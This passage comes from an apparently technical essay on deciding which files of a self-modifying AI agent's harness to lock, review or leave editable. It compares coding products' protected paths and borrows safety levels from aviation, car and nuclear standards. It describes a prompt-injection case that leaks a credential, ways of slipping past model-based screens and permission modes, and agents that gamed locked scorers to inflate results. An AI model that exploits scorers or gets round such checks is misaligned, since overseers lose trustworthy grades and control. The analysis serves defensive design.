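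The right list depends on what a team wants to protect. Trinity's list would leave too much unlocked for a team that hopes to preserve the agent's good manners, while the survey's list includes more than a team needs just to keep commands inside a sandbox. There is little evidence yet about how well the designs work. Zou and colleagues have not yet measured AgentKernel's security under realistic conditions, and Bhattarai and Vu propose targets for Trinity, such as fewer than 5% wrongful blocks on ordinary tasks. Zhang tested Agent libOS and found no unauthorized effects and no wrongful denials in 119 cases, but the tests covered only one configuration and the attacks that its developer thought to try.

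### When a check has gaps

The stopping rule removes an arrow only if the check catches every violation, and real checks often don't. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintenance task in which a document tells an agent to update a public internet address record with a "deployment check" value from a local file. The value is actually the server's secret credential, and the update gives it to whoever controls the address. A checker that judges each call separately would approve both the read and the update, because each is allowed on its own.

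*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary computers have several layers at which to enforce a rule, while an agent often goes straight from a request in plain language to a tool call. Checking only at the tool call can leave gaps. For an agent that operates a web browser, a rule about mouse clicks would be nearly meaningless, since the same click can open a menu or send money.

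One approach is to move the check to where the violation is visible. The ceLLMate system checks the messages the browser sends to websites, because these show what a click does. Two other systems, CaMeL and FIDES, have the agent write a short program for the whole task before it acts, so a checker can examine how data would move from step to step.

Another reply is to keep any arrow that the check doesn't fully cover. If the checker can't recognize a leaked credential, the files that shape the agent's requests stay in the set for the property "no credential leaves the machine". A team can still remove them from the set for "no command writes outside the project folder", which the operating system can enforce completely. The team therefore has to apply the rule to one property at a time and lock every file that any of its properties requires.

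A checker can also perfectly enforce the wrong rules. Bhattarai and Vu consider this the most serious objection they discuss, because no procedure can decide in general whether a sequence of actions is safe. They propose writing cautious rules and accepting that some legitimate actions will need special approval. That seems reasonable for a bank's records, but users who have to approve a coding agent's actions every few minutes will be tempted to approve everything.

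### Tracking where data came from

The leaked credential shows the need for a check that tracks where data came from. Information-flow control does this by labeling each piece of data and comparing that label with the destination's label. In Trinity, the labels might run from "untrusted" through "internal" to "confidential". The credential would be confidential and the public record would not, so the checker would deny the update unless someone had explicitly released the data.

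Labels can also keep unreliable text out of important files. Agent libOS lets an operation require a minimum level of integrity in the data it uses. A team could require a high level for edits to `system_prompt.md`, which would keep out instructions planted in a web page but still allow edits based on high-integrity data.

The method struggles with language models for the same reason that slicing does. The model mixes everything it reads, so the cautious choice is to label its output with the most restrictive combination of labels in its input. Zou and colleagues give the example of a session that includes a user's preference, a private email and a passage from a website. Everything the agent learns in that session would be labeled both secret and untrusted, and most of it would be useless afterward. AgentKernel instead tries to identify which sources support each remembered item, but an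 attacker can blur the boundaries between sources and get an item a less restrictive label than it should have.

Zhang and colleagues' AGATE has both kinds of error. It recognizes reused data partly by matching fragments of text, and a call with a rewritten parameter got past it. It also produced denials in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. The scenarios are few, but the results suggest that tracking data by its content can be both too strict and too loose.

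### When the checker is a model

A team could try to shorten the list of safety-relevant parts for text-only conduct by having a second model screen the agent's replies. If the screen caught every harmful reply, the prompt and the context code could come off the list again. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build firm guarantees on such a component. Other defenses can rely on memory protection because the hardware applies it every time, but a checker that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to find.

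A model-based screen can protect quite well against accidents but poorly against someone who keeps trying variations of a forbidden request. If the screen missed 1% of forbidden requests and its errors were independent, an agent that made a single honest mistake would have a 1% chance of getting it through, while someone who tried 100 variations would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

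A model that reads the agent's text may not be independent either, because the text can change how it judges. For example, the security reviewer that Roesner and Kohno added to SICA accepted the first insecure proposal. Bhattarai and Vu argue more generally that suitable content can cross any boundary a model learns from content. They call this a theorem, but they only sketch the proof, and it addresses whether such a boundary can be guaranteed, not how often a good screen would fail.

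*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) offers a partial answer by keeping classifiers out of the TCB and requiring only that the system enforce their verdicts predictably. If a classifier marks a file as confidential, ordinary code then prevents the file from leaving. This guarantees that marked files stay inside, but a confidential file can still leave if the classifier fails to mark it. Keeping all confidential files inside therefore depends on the classifier, so for that property the classifier is in the TCB whether or not the design lists it.

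A model-based check is better used in addition to enforced limits. In AgentKernel, the operating system still restricts what a tool can touch after a classifier approves it. Refusals and other text-only conduct may have no enforced limit to fall back on. In that case, a model-based check reduces the harm that a bad edit to `system_prompt.md` can do, but not enough to justify treating the file as harmless.

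### Leaving a part out of the TCB

A team can also shorten its list of trusted components without changing what the system depends on. AGATE adds a set of checks to existing agent harnesses without modifying their code. Its trusted computing base (TCB) includes those checks and the parts of the harness that pass tool calls to them, deliver genuine approvals and protect the stored rules. Zhang and colleagues warn that leaving the rest of the harness out of the TCB "does not remove these dependencies".

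The warning is especially important for a self-modifying agent, because the agent may be able to edit the code that passes calls to the checks. Zou and colleagues raise a similar concern about Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine runs in the same process as the agent. Other code in that process could change the rules or skip the check. In the sample repository, this arrangement would therefore leave `agent_loop.py` in the set.

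An entry may leave the safety-relevant set only when a barrier has cut off its influence. Running the checker as a separate process is such a barrier only if the agent has no way to act without going through it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that AgentKernel's guarantees fail if the agent keeps a stray password, direct access to files or some other connection to its tools, and they leave preventing this to whoever installs the system. In the sample repository, a forgotten access token in the loop's settings would be enough to bypass the checker. If any tool call can still run while the checker is switched off, `agent_loop.py` has to stay locked.

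## What current agents lock and what they leave editable

Existing coding agents have boundaries of this kind. Product developers mostly publish a list of paths that the agent can't change without an extra step. Designers of self-modifying agents more often divide the program into a fixed part and an editable part. Most of these boundaries cover fewer files than the stopping rule would list, and some are much easier to switch off.

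### Protected paths in coding products

Claude Code's list, in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, covers version-control data such as `.git`, command-line startup files such as `.bashrc`, editor settings such as `.vscode`, package manager and build tool configuration, and scripts that run when someone commits code. It also covers Claude Code's own settings, in `.claude` and `.mcp.json`. Many of these files can make another program run commands, sometimes long after the agent has finished.

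The session's permission mode determines what happens when the agent tries to edit one of these files. In Manual mode, and in a mode that accepts ordinary edits automatically, a person has to approve the edit. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier decides. The `dontAsk` mode, meant for automated runs, denies the edit, and `bypassPermissions` allows it. Plan mode normally leaves the decision to the classifier or a person, but it allows the edit in terminal sessions that can switch to `bypassPermissions`.

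According to Anthropic, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions, so in ordinary use a classifier model decides whether the agent may edit its own settings. The list therefore usually triggers a review of an edit and doesn't block it outright. A user can make it stricter by starting the session with `--restricted`, which stops the classifier from approving these edits, or by adding a deny rule, which works in every mode.

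The application itself makes this check. Claude Code also has a sandbox that the operating system enforces, but Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that the sandbox covers only shell commands, while the file-editing tools go through the permission system. Anthropic said it protected the paths to prevent accidental corruption of the repository and of Claude's configuration. Prompts and classifiers are better suited to preventing accidents than to stopping deliberate evasion.

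The list also omits the standing instructions in the `CLAUDE.md` file in the project's main folder. In auto mode, the agent can edit that file without review, and the classifier reads it when judging the agent's actions. An agent could therefore change part of the input to the check on its own actions, though it isn't clear how much this would sway the classifier. The agent's memory notes are usually exempt from protection too, even though they carry over into later sessions.

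OpenAI's Codex has a much shorter list but stronger enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` and their contents stay read-only in any folder where the agent may write. The operating system enforces this on the commands Codex runs, so Codex can't use a script to edit the files instead. This sandbox stays on even when approval prompts are switched off.

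The protection doesn't apply in full-access mode, which has no sandbox, or to any command that a person or an automatic reviewer allows to run outside the sandbox. A custom permission profile can also make `.codex` writable. Administrators can block full access across a company. The settings in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* do this by allowing only the read-only and workspace-write modes.

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, also relies on the operating system. Zed's *Sandboxing* describes a sandbox for the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools, in which a command can write almost anywhere in the project but never to Git's data. Approving writes to the whole disk doesn't lift that restriction. But the user can approve running a command without the sandbox, and if the sandbox can't start on Linux, Zed may run the command anyway and show a warning. Codex instead refuses to run a command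 on macOS if the system can't enforce the chosen policy.

Zed's developers designed the sandbox to withstand a determined attacker, not just a careless agent, but it doesn't cover the agent's file-editing tool, which has separate permission rules in the application. Zed's *Tool permissions* notes that the only built-in rules concern dangerous deletion commands. The default settings include example rules for protecting passwords and private keys, but the user has to switch them on.

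In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the agent asks for confirmation before changing certain files. GitHub (2025) announced this feature in September 2025. Users choose the files with patterns, such as one that matches all filenames ending in `.env`. The check is separate from sandboxing and applies only to supported edits. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* cautions that it doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools, and that auto-approval modes can bypass it.

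| Product | What it protects in a project | What enforces the protection | When the protection lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Git data, startup files, editor and build configuration, its own settings | The application | In `bypassPermissions` mode, or whenever a person or the classifier approves |
| Codex | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | The operating system | In full-access mode, or for a command with approval to leave the sandbox |
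| Zed | Git data | The operating system, for terminal commands | When a command runs without the sandbox |
| VS Code | Files that match the user's patterns | The application | For many shell commands, and in auto-approval modes |

Zed and OpenAI both warn that a file the agent writes inside a sandbox may later run outside it, which is a limit even if the sandbox is perfect. For example, the agent might edit a build script that a person later runs in an ordinary terminal. The sandbox restricts the agent's commands, but not other programs that later use the files. In the sample repository, `build.sh` could therefore still influence the permission check even if every command the agent ran stayed inside the sandbox.

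None of the sixteen entries in the sample repository is on Claude Code's list or in a folder that Codex or Zed protects. Leaving them out is sensible for a product, because its developers can't predict the file names in every customer's project. But a team that uses one of these agents to maintain a separate harness gets no protection for that harness by default. The team can add its own, for example by giving `permissions.yaml` a deny rule in Claude Code or marking it as read-only in a Codex permission profile. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes these profiles, which are still in beta.

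### The Infinity Machine

A self-modifying agent needs a boundary between the code it can edit and the code it can't. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes one of the clearest. The system, which Ganesan tested in October 2026, is a research agent that works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit or a better code. It has an immutable part, the kernel, and an editable part, the genome.

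The genome contains the agents' prompts, tools, skills and a list of lessons from earlier runs. It also contains the procedure the meta agent follows to propose changes to the genome. The kernel contains the scorers, the hidden test data, the archive of earlier versions, the spending limits and the gate that accepts or rejects changes. Ganesan used the genome for anything the agent might have a legitimate reason to change and the kernel for anything that would let the agent change its own grade.

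This is close to the evidence reading of safety relevance, but the kernel also enforces some limits. Agents work in sandboxes that don't contain the kernel's files, so they can't read the hidden tests or edit the scorers. The kernel records tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

A proposed change goes through these steps:

1. The meta agent reads records of recent runs, picks a weakness and proposes one edit, with a statement of the evidence, the cause and the improvement it expects.
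2. The kernel checks that the edit touches only files in the genome, that it changes no more than twelve files, and that every kernel file is identical to the original, byte for byte.
3. The kernel tests the edited version on three tasks that guide development and two held-out tasks.
4. It rejects the edit if the score on either set falls by more than 0.03, or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
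5. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review, since such a large gain might come from a flaw in the test.

The second step is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. A program can compare two files byte by byte without predicting an edit's effects, which no tool can do for every edit. The later thresholds are less reliable. Before any edit, the system scored 0.927 on the development tasks and 1.000 on the held-out ones. If 1 is the highest possible score, no edit could have raised either score by the 0.3 needed to trigger human review. The cost limit also applies to each edit separately, so five accepted edits could together raise the cost more than sevenfold.

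The five tasks are ordinary programming problems, such as reading a data file or packing items into bins. An edit that removed a caution from a prompt could pass all of them. The Infinity Machine therefore protects its grades much better than it protects its agents' conduct, though agents that work in a sandbox and can't publish anything have fewer ways to do harm.

The gate has graded only one self-written change, so there is little evidence about how the boundary would hold up under sustained self-modification. That change added four lessons to the genome. It raised the development score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the held-out score at 1.000, but the new version cost 2.02 times as much, so the gate rejected it. The original genome produced all of the system's discoveries.

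### Locked scorers that agents still exploited

The Infinity Machine's scorers provide better evidence, since agents tried to get high scores from them in 104 recorded runs. The agents exploited flaws in the scoring four times, usually within one round of proposals, without changing any locked file.

One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers, with size measured by the number of adjustable values, or parameters. An agent took an existing five-parameter network and moved four of the values into the surrounding program as constants. The scorer then counted only one parameter, although the network was no simpler. In a search for quantum error-correcting codes, a partial-credit formula scored a failed attempt higher (0.8127) than a code that worked (0.80).

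The other two cases came from a search for planets in telescope data. Agents submitted instrument glitches and hundreds of doubtful single events because the scorer gave credit for them. When Ganesan applied a stricter scorer to one of these catalogs, its public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5, and its score on the hidden data fell from 77.5 to 21.75. The hidden test had some of the same flaws as the public one, so hiding the data had not been enough. Of the 39 runs that appeared to improve on their starting point, 8 got at least part of the gain from a scorer that Ganesan later fixed.

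Locking a scorer protects it from harmful changes, but also preserves any flaws until a person notices them. Ganesan found that the best remedies were hidden tests and attempts to fool the scorer before relying on it. Reading the agents' notes also helped, because in two of the four cases an agent had described the loophole before Ganesan found it in the scores.

Checking the scorer by machine can fail too. In a later experiment, one agent wrote the scorer for a sorting problem and another tried to fool it. The kernel confirmed that the scorer gave the right answers on eight known cases and rejected 23 attempted exploits. But the scorer would have given a better solution a lower score. The checks tested whether it accepted valid solutions, not whether it ranked them correctly. The error did no harm because the agents never found a better solution.

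Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden tests or escape a sandbox, but did not search the records systematically for such attempts.

### Ouroboros

Ouroboros, which Razzhigaev and colleagues built, leaves much more editable. The agent can rewrite its core code, tools, prompts and context assembly, and the new version then handles later work. A launcher and supervisor outside the repository start and stop the agent, which can't raise its own spending limit with its ordinary tools.

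The owner chooses one of three modes for edits to the agent's repository:

| Mode | Ordinary harness files | Governance files |
|---|---|---|
| Light | No edits | No edits |
| Advanced | Edits allowed, subject to review | No edits |
| Pro | Edits allowed, subject to review | Edits allowed, subject to review |

The governance files set the rules for the agent's conduct and for changing its code. They include a written constitution, which the harness loads in full for every task and reviewers use as their standard. Before each commit, a panel of models reviews the proposed change. The software takes a digital fingerprint of the change before and after the review, so the agent can't get approval for one edit and then commit another.

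Razzhigaev and colleagues audit model changes as configuration changes, because a new model may refuse different requests, be easier to mislead with planted text or cost far more, while everything looks the same to the user. In their main deployment, model routing instructions go through a separate channel that only the operator can use. In the sample repository, this would mean protecting `model_routes.yaml`. The Infinity Machine's rule alone might leave that file editable, because the file doesn't determine a grade.

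The main deployment, an agent called Hope, ran for 161 days up to August 6, 2026. Its code was changed in 1,085 commits, 94.2% of them written by Hope itself. Reviewers examined 1,522 attempted edits and recently blocked 63.5% of attempts. If they had blocked that share over the whole period, only about 556 edits would have passed, roughly half the number of commits. The rate may have risen over time, or some commits may not have gone through the same recorded review.

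A high block rate shows that the review isn't a formality, but it doesn't show how well the review protects anyone. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't separate edits blocked for safety reasons from those blocked for ordinary bugs. They also acknowledge that the reviewing models can share blind spots with the agent. In the cheaper of two review settings, no reviewer checks how an edit fits with the rest of the repository, where an edit that looks harmless by itself would be most likely to cause trouble.

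The review code itself is in the repository that the agent can edit, whereas the Infinity Machine keeps its gate in the kernel. Hope's reviews of its own code kept failing because they contained too much text, so the agent rewrote the code that selects which files go into a review, giving priority to those with the most connections to other files. This was probably a useful repair, but it also changed what the agent's reviewers would see. Under the stopping rule, that selection code would need the same protection as the review.

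### What other self-modifying agents keep fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents mostly leave the agent's whole program editable and lock the procedure that surrounds it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in this line of research rewrite their own code while the surrounding procedure stores the versions, tests them and chooses which one to modify next.

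The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on selection by benchmark score instead of reviewing each commit, while SICA has a review committee as an additional check. Hyperagents makes more of the system editable, including the instructions for proposing changes, so mainly the outer loop stays fixed.

This arrangement is simple, and it leaves the agent plenty of room to improve. Liu and colleagues' system kept the model fixed and changed only the software around it, raising the share of solved tasks on a programming benchmark from 50.8% to 93.3%. But anything inside the agent's program is editable by default, including logging code that the scorer may depend on, which is how the Darwin Gödel Machine's log markers became editable. The boundary also doesn't protect the user from flaws that the benchmark rewards, as Roesner and Kohno showed with poisoned tasks.

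### Blocklists and allowlists

Claude Code's protected paths and Ouroboros's governance files are blocklists, so the agent may edit anything not on the list. The Infinity Machine uses an allowlist, so the agent may edit only what is on it. Codex combines the two. Its sandbox lets the agent write only to certain folders, and a short blocklist applies inside them. The approaches differ most when the repository changes after someone writes the list.

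Suppose the agent moves the website rules from `permissions.yaml` into a new file, `web_rules.yaml`. If a blocklist names only the old file, the agent can edit the new one. An allowlist locks the new file until someone adds it to the list, unless the agent creates it in a folder that is already editable. Most allowlists work by folder, so they are safe only if the harness never loads its permission rules from an editable folder.

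A blocklist has to grow with the software it covers, because each new way to load code or settings leaves a gap in the list until someone notices it. Anthropic's current list includes the code of certain extensions, which Claude Code reloads and runs when a file changes, the stored copy of a company's central settings, and configuration files that the user names when starting a session. An older version had none of these entries.

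A path that doesn't exist yet is harder to protect. On Linux, Zed sets its file restrictions once, when the sandbox starts, so an agent in a folder without Git data could create that data during the session. Codex prevents this on Linux by blocking protected paths even when they don't exist, according to *Linux sandbox*, a technical note on Codex.

The same problem can arise with permissions. Once a company lists which Codex permission profiles its staff may use, Codex denies all others, including any that OpenAI adds later. A blocklist would allow each new profile until an administrator learned of it and blocked it.

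Renaming a file can remove its protection without changing its contents. If the agent moves `permissions.yaml` to `rules.yaml` and updates the code that reads it, a blocklist with the old name no longer protects it. The software has to check both the old and new paths, as Zed does when it applies permission patterns to moved and copied files. A symbolic link, a file that points to another file, creates a similar problem, so Claude Code checks where a link leads before allowing an edit.

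Even if the agent can't rename a protected file, a person might rename it during a cleanup and forget to update the list. With a blocklist, the agent can then edit the file without triggering an error. An allowlist's failures are more often visible, because the agent can no longer edit a harmless file that has moved out of an open folder, and someone will probably complain. The Infinity Machine's byte comparison is stricter than either list, because it counts removing or renaming a kernel file as a change to it.

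Neither kind of list works well for a file that mixes harmless and sensitive settings. In many JavaScript projects, for example, `package.json` holds the project's name and description, but it also lists outside packages and can contain commands that run during installation. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the documentation for the data company's coding agent, includes `package.json` among the files that need approval, so the agent asks for approval even to correct a typo in the description. The file isn't on Claude Code's list, so Claude Code in auto mode can let a change to the installation commands through without review.

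One remedy is to make the sensitive setting ineffective in the editable file. If a project settings file sets a session to start in auto mode or `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code ignores that setting, though it accepts less risky modes from the same file. A person has to choose the risky modes elsewhere, such as in their personal settings. This is more precise than locking the whole file, but it is a small blocklist, so the developers have to recognize each dangerous value in advance. Splitting the file in two avoids that problem but requires changing the code that reads it.

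The order of the rules can matter as much as their content. In Snowflake's agent, the last matching pattern takes precedence, so a user who adds a broad approval rule at the end can cancel all the protections above it. In Codex's permission profiles, a rule for a specific path overrides a rule for a broader one, and the stricter rule applies when two cover the same path. This makes it harder to open a protected file by accident.

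### The cost in blocked work

A short blocklist interrupts the agent only when it tries to edit a listed file, but each file added contributes to what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt. Adding `package.json` protects the installation commands but also adds a prompt to many routine updates.

Even a very short list of locked items can block common work. Zed's sandbox never permits writing to Git's data, which a commit requires, so an agent that wants to commit from the terminal has to ask to run the command without the sandbox. A user who agrees also removes every other restriction for that command. A separate tool that could only make commits would let the agent commit without removing those restrictions.

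An allowlist shifts more of the work to the people who maintain the closed part. In the Infinity Machine, a fault in the kernel kept the first 16 runs from reaching the system's memory, so the agent couldn't learn from them until Ganesan fixed it. Agents also found mistakes in the operator's files. One checking program crashed because someone hadn't filled in parts of it, and the agents worked around the problem and reported it. Letting agents read locked files and suggest repairs would reduce this work, though they shouldn't see some files, such as hidden tests.

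Ganesan probably kept some things in the kernel that didn't need to be there. The kernel assigns each agent a named strategy, such as rewriting the algorithm or speeding up its inner loop. In the first 16 runs, only one strategy improved a score. Ganesan wrote new ones by hand for mathematical problems, and the next session on one such problem produced one of the system's four new results in quantum information. The wording of a strategy doesn't let an agent alter its own grade, so by Ganesan's rule it could have been in the genome. Ganesan now plans to let the meta agent propose strategies and use the gate to accept or reject them.

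## Giving each file a level of protection

Ganesan's plan for the strategies is neither a lock nor free editing. A team can use intermediate treatments like this throughout a harness by giving each file one of four protection levels:

- The agent can't change a locked file. A person makes the change from an account that the agent can't use, though the agent may suggest it.
- The agent can edit a human-reviewed file, but the edit takes effect only after a person approves it.
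- An edit to a test-gated file takes effect if it passes a fixed set of tests that the agent can't change.
- An edit to a free file takes effect immediately.

### Two levels or four

A yes-or-no boundary is easier to manage because a program can enforce it by comparing files byte by byte, and the team has only one boundary to argue about. Four levels create three boundaries, and the two middle levels depend on how good the reviewer or the tests are. Teams also tend to move files to looser levels for convenience, since loosening a file saves time every week, while the harm from a level that is too loose may take months to appear, if anyone notices it at all.

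Locked and unlocked are too few options, because many files suit neither. Locking `system_prompt.md` would stop the agent from clarifying an ambiguous instruction, but leaving it unlocked would let the agent delete "Ask before deleting files you did not create" without review. A reviewer who reads each edit can allow the first change and refuse the second.

Grading files one at a time can also miss how small changes add up, which Gertler and colleagues call "progressive envelope degradation". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers, similarly warns that failures with minor or major effects separately may be hazardous or catastrophic together. A team can reduce the problem by treating a change to several files according to the strictest level among them. Reviewers can also compare the harness with the last version a person approved, instead of looking only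 at the latest edit. This weakness is not a reason to prefer a yes-or-no boundary, which has the same problem with the files it leaves unprotected.

### Aviation software levels

Aircraft engineers grade a part by the worst effect its failure could have. The FAA sorts failures into five classes and limits how often each may happen. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns software a level from A to E based on the class. The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet, such as showing that tests cover every requirement.

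| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Distress or injuries, much more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
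| Minor | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and B, the strictest, have almost the same number of objectives, but level A requires someone other than the author to verify many more of them. The protection levels for a harness also differ mainly in who checks the work.

Under the FAA's approach, the severity of a failure determines how rigorously a program has to be developed. The FAA doesn't expect anyone to show by testing that a complex program fails less than once in a billion hours, because such a program can have too many possible states to test. A level A program therefore has evidence of careful development but no measured failure rate.

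Even when equipment has no safety effect, its maker has to show that it can't harm other equipment, for example by starting a fire. This applies to a passenger entertainment system, although its maker doesn't have to show that it plays films reliably. A simple inspection is usually enough to rule out harm, unless the isolation from other systems is complicated. The same condition suits `ui_theme.css`, which can be free only if it can't affect anything that matters.

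### Car safety levels and freedom from interference

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, also considers how often a dangerous situation arises and whether the driver can still prevent harm. Schildbach (2018) describes the scoring in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (0 to 3), exposure (0 to 4) and controllability (0 to 3, where 3 means the driver can do little), and add the ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. Lower totals, or a zero on any rating, require only ordinary quality management.

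Suppose a fault could kill someone (3) in a situation that drivers meet very often (4). If the driver can hardly do anything to avoid the harm (3), the total is 10 and the part needs level D. If almost any driver could avoid it (1), the total is 8 and the part needs only level B.

Schildbach points out that self-driving cars generally don't get this reduction, because there may be nobody on board who can intervene. The same is true of an agent that works overnight. The same bad edit is less dangerous when the user watches every step, so a file's level can depend on how people use the agent.

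A car part that serves several safety goals takes the highest level among them. Programs that share a computer also all take the highest level among them, unless the developer can show freedom from interference. *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) quotes the standard's 2011 edition, which defines freedom from interference as the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. In a cascading failure, one part's failure makes another part fail.

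ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, covers three ways one program can interfere with another. It can overwrite the other program's memory, take up its processing time or corrupt the data it receives. An edited `agent_loop.py` could interfere with the permission checker in similar ways, by overwriting its rules, flooding it with requests or sending it malformed tool calls. Running the checker as a separate process under its own account prevents the overwriting. The team still needs to limit how many requests the loop can send and how much disk space it can fill, and the checker should block any tool call it can't log.

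Designers also need a plan for when the separation fails. They have to show that they can control a breach of independence before they may use lower levels, according to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026), which covers computers that run critical and ordinary programs side by side.

A car maker can avoid all this by developing every program on the computer to the highest level that any of them needs. ZVEI describes this as typical when most of the software is safety-related. It requires no separation and doesn't slow the software down, but it makes development more expensive and outside code harder to include. Errors can still spread, since a high level doesn't make code error-free. The equivalent for a harness is to lock everything. Separation is the better choice if the sensitive parts are few and rarely change. The separating mechanism then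 needs the highest level, which in the sample repository means locking `sandbox_profile`.

### Two classifications in nuclear plants

US nuclear regulators started with a mostly yes-or-no boundary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) explains that equipment counted as "safety-related" if a plant needed it to withstand a fixed list of possible accidents. The label brought strict requirements for testing, documentation and staff qualifications, even if the item contributed little to the plant's risk.

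In 1997 the commission let the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, use lighter quality assurance for low-risk items. The plant's operator gained less than it had hoped, because earthquake, environmental and engineering-code requirements still applied whenever it replaced one of those items. It asked for exemptions from many more rules in 1999 and received them in 2001. A software team could also gain less than it hoped from moving a file from human review to a test gate if another company policy still required two approvals for every change.

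The commission then wrote a general rule, 10 CFR 50.69, which plants may adopt voluntarily. The current text, eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, keeps the old label and adds a second test of whether losing the item's function could significantly affect risk, safety margins or the plant's layers of defense. Together, the two tests sort items into four Risk-Informed Safety Classes (RISC). The harness examples are only analogies.

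| Formal label | Safety significance | Class | Comparable part of a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | High | RISC-1 | `permission_check.py` |
| Not safety-related | High | RISC-2 | `compactor.py` |
| Safety-related | Low | RISC-3 | The comments inside `permission_check.py` |
| Not safety-related | Low | RISC-4 | `ui_theme.css` |

A team that sorted its files by name would miss the RISC-2 entries. The rule relaxes requirements only for RISC-3 and RISC-4, and plants still have to inspect and test RISC-3 items. A panel with experts in risk, safety analysis, operations, design and systems engineering assigns the classes, using a peer-reviewed risk model of that plant. The panel has to classify whole systems, so a plant can't select only the components whose requirements it wants to relax. A harness team can do the same by classifying every file, including those that never slow the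 agent down.

### No failure rates for edits

A harness team can't borrow the risk model, because nobody has failure rates for harness edits. A plant can use the records of many similar pumps to estimate how often one will fail to start. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, quotes the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, on why this doesn't work for software. Programs are generally specific to one application, so historical data can't supply a failure probability. The standard instead bases risk on how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has over the danger. A harness team can do the same. For example, `permission_check.py` has more control than `compactor.py` because it controls whether a command runs, while `compactor.py` only influences which commands the model requests.

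Schildbach adds that software doesn't fail at random the way hardware does. A worn valve may stick on any given day, but a permission check that mishandles file names with spaces will do so every time.

Measuring how often each edit leads to a dangerous action would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that a new compactor leads to one in fewer than one run in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the next edit would make the result outdated. ISO 26262 sometimes lets a maker rely on a component's record in use, but a self-modifying agent keeps replacing the component.

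Adding reviewers doesn't produce a reliable rate either. Schildbach cites research showing that independent teams writing the same program are likely to make the same errors, and two language models with similar training could easily overlook the same edit. So if each model misses 10% of bad edits, the two together could miss more than the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

ISO 26262 also does not cover deliberate attacks. Past accidents are weak evidence of what an optimizer or an attacker searching for gaps will find, so a file that either would target needs a stricter level than its accident history alone would justify.

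### Five questions in order

Without failure rates, a team can still assign levels by asking what a part does and what would catch a mistake in it. The first answer that assigns a level settles the matter:

1. Does the part enforce a limit, grade work or keep records? If so, lock it.
2. Can it influence such a part without passing an independent check? If so, lock it until the team adds a check.
3. Does it carry conduct that nothing enforces, or could it do other harm within the limits? If not, leave it free.
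4. Would a fixed test catch a bad change? If not, require human review.
5. Could the team reverse a bad change in time? If so, use a test gate. If not, require human review.

The first two questions are about the harness's design, so the team can answer them without predicting what a particular edit will do. A part that enforces a limit gets a lock even if its tests are excellent, because an agent looking for a gap needs only one case the tests miss.

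For the fourth question, a test counts only if the agent can't edit it or see its hidden cases. It must also measure safety, which a bug-fixing benchmark doesn't.

The fifth question covers the consequences of a change as well as the file itself, because a team can restore an old prompt in seconds but can't recall an email the agent has already sent. Razzhigaev and colleagues explain that Ouroboros can restore an earlier reviewed version of itself without a new review. Skipping the review is sensible for most files but risky for `permissions.yaml`, because the earlier rules may be looser.

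A team also has to notice a change soon enough to reverse it. When aircraft designers can't eliminate a serious hidden fault, the FAA accepts the fault if its failure rate multiplied by the time it can stay hidden is at most 1 in 1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours. A harness team doesn't know the failure rate, but it can shorten the time a fault stays hidden by running its tests more often.

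### The sixteen entries

The levels below assume that the permission check and the logger run in the separate checker, which has its own tool formats and build and draws its own approval screen. Without the separate checker, eight more entries would need locks under the second question. The checker's two small build files also need locks, although they are not among the original sixteen.

| Entry | Level | Deciding question | Reason |
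|---|---|---|---|
| `permission_check.py` | Locked | 1 | Decides whether each tool call runs |
| `permissions.yaml` | Locked | 1 | Holds the rules for that decision |
| `sandbox_profile` | Locked | 1 | Limits what a running command can reach |
| `logger.py` | Locked | 1 | Produces the records people use to find harm |
| `log_schema.json` | Locked | 1 | A missing or renamed field can hide events from a monitor |
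| `grader.py` | Locked | 1 | Determines which edits survive |
| `safety_tests/` | Locked | 1 | Shows whether the limits still work |
| `system_prompt.md` | Human-reviewed | 4 | Holds rules that no code enforces, and tests can't cover every sentence |
| `model_routes.yaml` | Human-reviewed | 4 | A new model can change all of the agent's conduct at once |
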